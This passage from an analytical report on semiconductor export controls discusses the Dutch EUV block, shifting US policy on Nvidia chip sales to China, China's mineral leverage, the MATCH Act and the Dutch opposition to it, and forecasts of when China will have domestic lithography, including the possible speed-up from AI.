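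A rival could also skip training by using a model someone else trained. Companies sometimes publish a model's parameters and cannot withdraw them afterward, and Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors or states may steal parameters that stay private. On the assumptions used above, 1,000 Ascend 950DTs could run about 25,000 copies of the model, and SMIC would need about 35 wafers to make those chips.

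## Whether governments keep the controls in place

A country limited to 7 nm fabs is less constrained if its companies can buy better chips abroad, so how long control lasts depends partly on which exports governments keep blocking. The Dutch block on EUV machines has stayed in place since 2019, but American policy on selling Nvidia's chips to China has changed at least five times in four years.

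### The block on EUV machines

During Donald Trump's first term, a Chinese customer ordered an EUV machine from ASML. American parts made up too small a share of the machine for Washington to block the sale itself, so the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had to persuade the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop it. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X, gives this account. The article is partisan and opposes the latest American legislation, but the outline of its account matches press reports from the time.

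The block has now lasted seven years, under three Dutch prime ministers and through two changes of party in the White House. It is probably easier to maintain than other controls because the Dutch and US governments can each stop a sale. ASML needs a Dutch licence, and its light sources come from its subsidiary in California. Controls on etching tools are probably harder to maintain because American and Japanese firms both sell them, so China can get some if either the US or Japan allows sales.

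### Buying ahead of the rules

The other equipment controls needed several governments to act together, which took most of a year. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022. It reached an informal agreement with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023, and the three governments never published the text. Japan's licensing rules took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules two months after that. Even then, ASML could ship machines under existing licences until the end of 2023.

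Chinese fabs used the time to buy equipment. China made up about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. An investigation led by John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, found a similar rise across five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Amuse on X reports that their sales to Chinese state-owned companies rose from $9.5 billion to $26.2 billion over the same period.

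These yearly totals can't show how much buying each rule caused. Chinese subsidies would have raised sales anyway, and in 2023 ASML had machines to spare because customers elsewhere were delaying orders. The effect of the HBM controls is clearer, since most of Samsung's HBM shipments to China came in the month between the announcement and the start date.

Stockpiled machines delay the effect of any later rule. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough immersion machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If so, a ban on new machines starting in early 2027 might not limit their growth until about 2030.

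### Allowing, limiting and allowing Nvidia's sales

The US government can decide alone whether Nvidia may sell chips to China, and it has changed its policy on these sales more often than its policy on chipmaking machines.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, which have slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Bars the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
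| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July and August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allows the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case | Few reach mainland China |
| November 2026 | Restricts sales to overseas data centres that give Chinese companies remote access | Beijing warns of countermeasures |

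The January 2026 rule ended a presumption that officials would refuse a licence. Its conditions included testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff, and a limit on exports to China of half the quantity that a company shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of American export control, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

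US officials approved far more AI chips for China than China received. Records released by a House committee list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

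Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the three months to 25 October, and said in November that it had stopped shipping, without giving a reason. The $2.4 billion covers the whole product generation that includes the H200. It would buy about 96,000 chips at an illustrative price of $25,000 each.

Reuters reported a much higher count, with about 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each (as relayed in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). At the same price, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

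An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire 2026 output at the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s. The chips in Hong Kong would therefore add two-thirds of a year of Huawei's production to China's computing power, and the 879,000 that Washington approved would add about a full year's.

Beijing blocked most of these H200 chips because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors, even though those companies were short of computing power. This is evidence against the idea that a supplier can restore a customer's dependence by resuming sales. Japan went back to buying Chinese rare earths after the 2010 dispute, but its government, unlike Beijing, had not spent years preparing to do without the foreign supply. Chinese companies would evidently have bought more H200s if they could, so whether the block lasts also depends on how long Beijing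 will accept the shortage.

Official sales don't include every chip that reaches China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in published Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the US government has never allowed China to buy. The developers could have smuggled the chips in or rented them abroad. The November 2026 rule targets renting, and Martin Lau, president of the Chinese company Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China".

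### China's minerals and the truce

China has its own chokepoints. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, along with about 80 percent of natural graphite and 36 percent of mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. It also mines 60 percent and refines 91 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*.

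China has used its hold on mineral supplies to respond directly to American measures. In December 2024, after Washington restricted HBM and more chipmaking tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It put export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, during the tariff dispute, and widened them in October. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce later that month in Busan, South Korea.

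Under the truce, the United States suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. China suspended its new rare-earth controls. It also allowed Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to resume exports from its Chinese plants of chips that carmakers needed. China had stopped those exports after the Dutch government took control of the company.

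In 2025 Washington reportedly gave up its five-week halt on design software, the affiliates rule and the ban on the H20, all measures less than a year old. It kept the equipment controls of 2022 to 2024. A negotiator can offer to drop a new rule without admitting that an established policy was wrong, and before companies have rearranged their business around it. Older controls may therefore be less likely to be bargained away, though the evidence comes from only one truce.

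The truce and China's pause on its wider rare-earth controls both expire on 10 January 2027. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports runs to 27 January. In November 2026, Beijing extended the pause and the suspension by only about two months. China's general licensing requirements remain in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Chinese officials could therefore slow shipments without formally ending the truce.

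China said the data-centre rule broke an understanding between the two leaders, yet it extended its suspension of the gallium ban eight days after Washington issued the rule. So a new American restriction doesn't automatically bring back the mineral ban. But China may have been saving its response for the January talks.

China's threat to withhold minerals should weaken as buyers find other sources, which they tend to keep. After the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, affected American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier outside China, according to research cited in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief*. That research covers ordinary goods, and starting to refine rare earths or gallium outside China probably takes longer, which gives Beijing several more years to demand something in return for every American control.

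### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would extend the equipment controls from particular fabs to all of China. As introduced, the bill covers all immersion lithography machines and names five Chinese chipmakers: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which the United States would apply its own law to their companies' products.

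On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 36 votes to 8. It also approved a bill on coordinating chip supply chains with allies, by 44 to 0, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Members of both parties evidently agree on working with allies, and a few objected when the amended bill threatened those allies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) differs in important ways from the Senate's version. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) and Amuse on X describe that version.

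| | House committee text | Senate version for the defence bill |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Servicing machines in the listed fabs | Needs a licence | Needs a licence, which officials would normally refuse |
| When Washington acts alone | Unless officials certify that all the allies have complied | If officials find that diplomacy has failed and more delay would harm national security |

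The effect of inaction, shown in the last row, could matter more than the deadlines. Under the House text, the controls take effect if an administration does nothing. The Senate version lets an administration avoid imposing them by never making the finding. According to Amuse on X, the Dutch trade minister has already said his government will ask the administration not to enforce the bill if it passes.

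The House text would also reach foreign products with any controlled American content, removing the threshold that forced Pompeo to negotiate over EUV. It would exempt fabs in China that foreign companies already own, which protects South Korean and Taiwanese firms. Officials would revise the list of controlled tools every year, looking for equipment that China can't produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. A tool could therefore come off the list once a Chinese firm could make a comparable one in high volume, unless it was on a fixed minimum list. The law would expire after five years.

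Supporters tried to attach the bill to the defence authorisation, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, had failed by the same route a year earlier, when Nvidia got it removed with White House support. But in November 2026 a scandal led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign for 11 days and drew attention to the company's compliance with export controls. Hindustan Times credits the scandal with reviving bills that had been stuck for more than a year.

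Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in a legislative package. One of the chip bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require a way to track exported chips. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. Congress had not yet released the final package or voted on it.

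### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government has formally rejected the MATCH Act. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing in November that "our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

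Dutch ministers object mainly to the United States using its own law to decide what a Dutch company may sell. They prefer to license exports case by case, and they have tightened their own rules under American pressure before. After the United States began to require licences for two of ASML's older immersion lithography models, the Dutch government extended its own controls to them in September 2024, and the American government handed the licensing over to the Dutch.

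They also have an economic reason. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion a year in sales, which would be most of its business in China, where it earned about €9.5 billion in 2025. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, gave a lower estimate of 14 to 15 percent of revenue. IO+ describes his figure as the effect of a full servicing ban, but it is more than half of what ASML earns from servicing worldwide, so it probably includes lost machine sales.

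ASML has already lost much of its Chinese business, but its total revenue still rose in 2025 as demand for AI chips grew. It expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026. The loss would hurt more in a slump, when toolmakers would also complain more to their governments.

### Do gaps or tighter rules do more damage?

Supporters of the bill argue that differences between countries' rules are gradually weakening the controls. A Chinese company can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. American toolmakers also lose sales to Dutch and Japanese rivals, so they have a reason to lobby against their own government's restrictions. *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), by the advocacy group FDD Action, supports the bill mainly as a way to remove these differences.

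The sales figures support their account of the past, but the bill would give China more time to buy. ASML probably sold China about 90 immersion machines in 2024. At that rate, China could buy about 60 more in 240 days and about 75 in 300. SMIC's 7 nm production in 2026 needed between 24 and 58 machines. Even at half the 2024 rate, the extra machines could be enough for all of SMIC's advanced lines.

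Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that cutting off the tools would stop China from making its own chips, probably for several years, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). But he overlooked the machines already in China. IO+ reports that without maintenance, yields on those machines would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months, though nobody has tested this on a fab as experienced as SMIC's. If this estimate is roughly right, softening the servicing clause gave up much of the bill's force, or at least left it to the officials who decide on the licences.

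Opponents argue that forcing allies to comply will divide them and help create a Chinese replacement industry. Three American trade associations, including one representing chip-equipment makers, warned senators in October that rigid rules would damage cooperation and encourage Chinese substitutes. Dassen also thinks the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Evidence from earlier controls is mixed on this.

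The claim that pressure divides allies is mostly a forecast. The Dutch resisted American demands in 2019 and again before 2023, but eventually complied both times. Those requests covered a few advanced machines, while the current one also covers ordinary production. Washington was also licensing hundreds of thousands of AI chips for China while asking the Dutch to give up sales of older scanners. An ally that suspects Washington will trade away its own controls has less reason to match them.

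The evidence suggests that gaps in the controls have done more damage so far than pressure on governments has. An agreement that covers servicing at the few fabs making 7 nm chips would probably achieve more than a broad ban on new machines, and the Dutch might accept it more easily. The pending U.S. Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

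### What seven years can tell about twenty

The EUV block has held for all seven years so far, but that is a short record. The table assumes that governments have the same chance of dropping the block every year. It shows how well different chances fit the record and what each implies for the next 20 years.

| Chance of dropping the block each year | Chance that it would have lasted the first 7 years | Chance that it lasts another 20 |
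|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 82% |
| 5% | 70% | 36% |
| 10% | 48% | 12% |
| 20% | 21% | 1% |

The record only about doubles the odds someone would have given beforehand to a 1 percent yearly chance of the block ending, compared with a 10 percent chance. Yet the block would probably last past 2046 at 1 percent and almost certainly wouldn't at 10 percent. The chance could rise if a Dutch or American government wants a large trade deal, and fall if AI comes to look more dangerous.

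The proposed laws would last much less than twenty years. The ban on Blackwell sales would be mandatory for only 18 months. The House version of the MATCH Act would last five years, so Congress would have to renew it around the end of 2031. The United States will also hold five presidential elections in the twenty years from 2026, and a president can usually loosen licensing without asking Congress.

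CoCom shows that an alliance can maintain an embargo for 45 years, but its members had little trade with the Soviet Union to lose. China, by contrast, still provides about a fifth of ASML's sales and an even larger share of Tokyo Electron's, and it refines nine-tenths of the rare earths used in the allies' magnets.

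## Forecasts of when China replaces foreign lithography

Even a ban that every government upholds will lose most of its effect once Chinese fabs can buy good enough machines at home. Forecasts of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2044, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. AI Futures Project, a research group, published the most detailed forecast in June 2026 with The Substrate (a publication, not the X-ray start-up Substrate).

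This section covers forecasts of two milestones. The first is large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese immersion DUV machines, and the second is large-scale commercial production at 5 nm or below on Chinese EUV machines. A machine that generates light but hasn't made chips, or a few working chips made in a laboratory, doesn't meet either milestone.

### Counting forward from ASML's dates

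The forecast uses two methods, and both do the same sum:

forecast year = Chinese starting year + years the same step took elsewhere

The industry-level method measures how long the whole field took to get from its first DUV machine to commercial 7 nm production. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production on immersion machines in 2018. Adding those 30 years to 2002, when SMEE was founded, gives a forecast of 2032. ASML sold its first DUV machine in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. Adding 27 years to 2011, the year of SMEE's first DUV machine, gives 2038.

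For EUV, the method counts the 23 years from the American consortium of 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm chips in 2020. It adds those 23 years to either 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a goal, or 2021, when Huawei took a central role in China's chipmaking efforts.

The product-level method matches the best Chinese machine to a similar ASML machine, then uses the years that followed ASML's machine to estimate how long China will need. In 2025 SMIC was testing a 28 nm immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, which AI Futures Project likens to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7 nm eight years later, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. The same method matches the Shenzhen EUV prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm chips.

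| Milestone and method | Earlier date | Later date | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm on immersion DUV, industry level | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 | 2035 |
| 7 nm on immersion DUV, product level | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 | 2034–35 |
| 5 nm on EUV, industry level | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 | 2041 |
| 5 nm on EUV, product level | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 | 2038 |

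AI Futures Project treats each midpoint as a median. It concludes that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that anyone who expects either in the 2020s needs strong reasons. It calls these dates base rates and expects forecasters to adjust them, but gives no adjusted dates or probabilities.

### What one company's history can support

The two methods agree closely on immersion DUV, but that is weak confirmation because both count to the same TSMC production date. Other reasonable starting dates would move the results by several years. In 2001, ASML assigned a team to build an EUV prototype, and counting from then instead of 1997 gives 2034 to 2040. China restarted its state lithography programme in 2008 after the 2002 effort fell short, and adding 30 years to 2008 gives 2038 instead of 2032.

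This match may overstate how advanced the Shenzhen prototype is, since it had not yet done what ASML's demonstration machines did by 2008. If it is closer to ASML's first prototype, which Reuters dates to 2001, the product-level method gives a forecast of 2044.

Other choices make the dates too late. Chipmakers moved to a new node when customers would pay for it, so the 30 years of DUV development include long periods of selling chips at older nodes. A country with one target and unlimited funding could go through those stages faster.

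Forecasts based on ASML's history also leave out the companies that failed. Nikon and Canon worked on EUV too but never brought an EUV machine to market. Including their attempts would give later dates, or none at all.

The published ranges show how much the answer depends on the choice of dates. They leave out the ordinary variation between one project and another, which is probably larger. Suppose that two-thirds of projects this difficult finish within a factor of 1.5 of the typical time. ASML's own time is one draw from that distribution and China's will be another, so two-thirds of the time they will differ by a factor of less than

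1.5^√2 = 1.77

A 13-year gap then becomes about 7 to 23 years, and the range for EUV widens from 2037–2039 to 2032–2048. The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration, but a much smaller one would be hard to justify for a machine that only one company has ever brought to market.

Another problem with using midpoints as medians is that nobody has attached probabilities to the ends of the ranges. Midpoints also leave out the chance that China never reaches the milestone, perhaps because it gives up or finds a way around EUV. If that chance is 20 percent, the overall median is the date by which 62.5 percent of the successful cases have finished. With the spread above, that moves the EUV median from 2038 to about 2041.

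### Reasons for an earlier or later date

AI Futures Project lists many reasons to adjust the dates, some of which favor an earlier date. China can hire ASML's former engineers, steal its files, buy second-hand parts and take older machines apart. It also knows which approach worked. ASML tried xenon in its light source before changing to tin, and a Chinese team can skip that step.

China also has more money than ASML had, and more reason to spend it. The third phase of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, several times what ASML spent on EUV, and lithography is one of its targets. ASML's early customers wanted tens of EUV machines a year, mostly to make smartphone chips. Chinese fabs could want more than 100 a year for AI chips.

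The reasons for a later date mostly concern what happens after a prototype works. Toolmakers improve their machines by running them in a busy fab, and Chinese fabs used to refuse to run domestic ones. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs." Export controls have made them less reluctant, but Chinese chipmakers are still less experienced partners than TSMC, Samsung and Intel were for ASML. Engineers at a fab with low yields may not be able to tell whether a fault comes from the new scanner or another step.

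China's suppliers are also weaker. Zeiss and TRUMPF were world leaders in optics and lasers before EUV, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of universities and state institutes. ASML's contracts bar its main suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. Even for the older DUV machines, Chinese companies make under 1 percent of the photoresist.

The factors that favor an earlier date shorten the time needed to choose a design, while those that favor a later date lengthen the time needed to make it reliable. ASML probably spent longer on reliability than on choosing a design, so copying may save less time than the number of its advantages suggests. SMEE's record also suggests this, since it built a 90 nm prototype in 2011 and has sold almost none since, though its customers could buy from ASML during those years.

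CSET surveyed seven industry experts in 2021, and they rated people with technical know-how as the input China most lacked, giving them about as much weight as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* estimated that only about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for chip-equipment companies abroad and that few went home, though those who did often got top jobs. China's recruitment campaign therefore doesn't need to attract many people to make a difference.

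In a Chinese journal, leading academics and executives from the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC proposed targets of stable 14 nm production on domestic equipment and a trial 7 nm production line. AI Futures Project presents the proposal as a hint of what China's five-year plan to 2030 could contain, and infers that large-scale 7 nm production would follow in the early 2030s. That timing is probably near the early end of the realistic range. China's 2015 plan called for domestic immersion machines before 2025, but reports of the first production runs came only in July 2026.

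### Other forecasts and their wording

ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If he meant that China reaches each milestone 10 to 15 years after ASML's customers, it would make 5 nm chips with EUV between 2030 and 2035. If he meant that catching up would take that long from 2024, the dates would be 2034 to 2039.

CSET asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. This question is hard to compare with any single milestone, because a country could print 5 nm chips for its own use on machines that nobody abroad would buy.

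In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. AI Futures Project points out that ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 to 2019.

In June 2026, volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus estimated that China would manufacture extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment domestically by May 2027 (*When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?*, 2023). A single prototype might meet the question's requirement for a "fully functional" machine. They gave a 90 percent chance that a Chinese firm would market an EUV machine before 2033, and an 87 percent chance that a Chinese fab would have a volume production process using EUV before then (*Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*).

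In late 2024, forecasters on a crowd-forecasting site run by the research organisation RAND gave a 45 percent chance that a Chinese organisation would produce EUV lithography machines before 2030. The question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), excluded prototypes and required a throughput of at least 90 wafers an hour.

The bank UBS forecast in September 2026 that China was unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS must mean commercial machines, since China already has a prototype.

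These forecasts are easier to compare when each is matched to the equivalent event in ASML's history. If the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 is equivalent to ASML's machines of 2006 to 2008, China is 17 to 19 years behind ASML.

| Event | ASML's year | China on the same schedule | Forecasts with similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine prints test chips | 2008 | 2025–2027 | Metaculus: May 2027 |
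| A chipmaker receives a pre-production machine | 2010 | 2027–2029 | Patel: by 2030; Metaculus: 90% for a marketed machine before 2033 |
| A high-volume machine ships | 2017 | 2034–2036 | RAND's crowd: 45% before 2030 |
| Chips made with EUV reach the market | 2019 | 2036–2038 | Metaculus: 87% for volume production before 2033; UBS: unlikely before 2036 |

The forecasts in the first two rows that sound far more optimistic than AI Futures Project's are consistent with it. Patel could be right about 2030 even if China doesn't start large-scale EUV production until 2038.

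Wording can't fully explain the last two rows, where the crowds expect volume production several years earlier than ASML's schedule allows. It could explain part of the gap, because the title of the Metaculus question covers any Chinese fab using EUV and doesn't mention who made the machine. Around September 2025, forecasters gave volume production a 90 percent chance and a marketed Chinese machine only 80 percent, which makes sense only if they thought a fab might use a machine that no Chinese firm sells, such as an import.

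China might plausibly import an EUV machine. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and the department has published no evidence. One smuggled machine would help Chinese engineers study the design but wouldn't support volume production.

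The crowds are probably too optimistic. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 75 percent chance that a Chinese chipmaker would reach 3 nm or better by 2030, which would be very hard without EUV. The groups are small, with 51 forecasters on volume production and 33 on the date of a domestic EUV machine. RAND didn't score its crowd's answers, so those forecasters had little reason to be careful.

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared that crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026), the panel was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had. Only the question about immersion machines, which had a deadline of January 2026, could have been settled by then, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either group can predict EUV.

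### Should the July 2026 machines change the forecast?

A month after the AI Futures Project's forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported the Chinese-made immersion machines. ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent that day. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecast. According to the headline of James's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026), published two days later, the first domestic scanner capable of 7 nm would be ready "by 2038", the last year in the forecast's range.

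The news and the forecast are about different things. AI Futures Project already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027. It expected that machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009, which could make 28 nm chips but was some way from high-volume production at 7 nm. The new machines arrived at most a year early. They still contain key Japanese parts, according to Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026), and their throughput, accuracy and long-term stability are unknown. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that delays at Chinese suppliers are holding back output this year and that fabs may need many months to qualify the machines. Gilli and colleagues don't think the five machines planned for 2026 count as mass production and describe them as still in development.

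The product-level forecast depends heavily on which year's ASML technology China is judged to have matched. If China's 2026 machine equals ASML's of 2009, China reaches 7 nm production six to nine years later, between 2032 and 2035, a year earlier than the previous estimate. UBS compares China's present abilities to ASML's in about 2004, the year ASML shipped its first immersion machine, and counting from there gives 2037 to 2040. UBS also expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years, which can be consistent with the later dates if those machines mostly make 28 nm chips.

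A forecaster who had expected the news should therefore change their forecast very little. Suppose they thought 7 nm production on Chinese machines was equally likely to come before or after 2035, and gave this news a 90 percent chance if it came before and a 70 percent chance if it came after. The news would raise their probability of production before 2035 from 50 to 56 percent.

AI Futures Project would be more impressed if SMIC installed many of the machines on its production lines. Orders alone would be weaker evidence, because Beijing's purchasing rules push chipmakers to buy domestic tools anyway. The number of wafers the machines process each month would be a better sign, but SMIC has no reason to publish it.

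Output matters as well as quality. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027, and is considering another 30 percent in 2028. Both increases together would bring it to about 220 a year, compared with the roughly 20 that China plans to build in 2027. But SMIC's 7 nm lines need only a few dozen scanners, so a Chinese supplier could weaken the controls even if it were far too small to threaten ASML's business.

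### How much AI could speed up the work

ASML developed EUV without the AI systems that Chinese engineers can use now. AI Futures Project thinks coding agents could already help, since an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code and the software that corrects mask patterns is also a large project. Later systems might simulate the machine well enough to replace some experiments, run laboratories automatically and learn more from each test. AI Futures Project says that how much AI will help is one of the largest uncertainties in its forecast.

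How much time this saves depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If a project would take T years, and AI makes a share p of it s times faster, the new length is

T × (1 − p + p/s)

For the 13-year product-level estimate for EUV, starting in 2025, that gives:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Date if that share goes 3 times faster | Date if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2038 | 2038 |
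| 20% | 2036 | 2035 |
| 40% | 2035 | 2033 |
| 60% | 2033 | 2030 |

Even doing 40 percent of the work instantly would save only about five years. The table also slightly overstates the time saved, because it applies the speed-up from 2025, before the more powerful systems exist.

Much of the remaining work is waiting for tests and manufacturing steps to finish. Testing whether a collector mirror survives 100 billion pulses takes 23 days at 50,000 pulses a second. Zeiss needs months to make some mirrors. A fab can't measure how a new scanner affects yield until it finishes the chips, which can take SMIC most of a year. Engineers can shorten some of these waits with partial test wafers. China could also buy more test equipment to run many trials at once, but each trial would still take as long.

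AI could also reduce the number of trials by predicting a failure from the first few days of data. It would need records of earlier failures, most of which belong to ASML and its suppliers. Gilli and colleagues argue that much of the knowledge isn't in any record, and give the example of an ASML engineer who caught a fault by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose. That is one anecdote, and better sensors might have caught the fault, but somebody has to know where to put them.

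AI and copying also save some of the same time. Better simulation might have shown ASML sooner that flattening the tin droplet gives more light, but a Chinese team can read about it. A forecaster who subtracts three years for copying and another three for AI may be counting some of the same years twice.

ASML can use AI too. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that ASML had invested $1.5 billion in the French AI developer Mistral. ASML has hundreds of EUV machines producing data in fabs, and about 10,000 support engineers whose repairs it can learn from. China has one known EUV prototype, so AI that learns from operating data should help ASML more. AI that reads published research and writes software should help China at least as much as ASML, because China has more of that work left to do.

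Equal gains from AI would still favour China if the goal is a fixed amount of computing power. If AI makes both sides work twice as fast, China reaches the EUV machine of 2020 in half the time, whatever ASML is selling by then. ASML's extra speed matters only to a government that cares about staying ahead. Working twice as fast may also less than double ASML's progress, because each new generation of its machines costs far more than the last, and the one planned after high-NA EUV, the current frontier, is still in feasibility studies.
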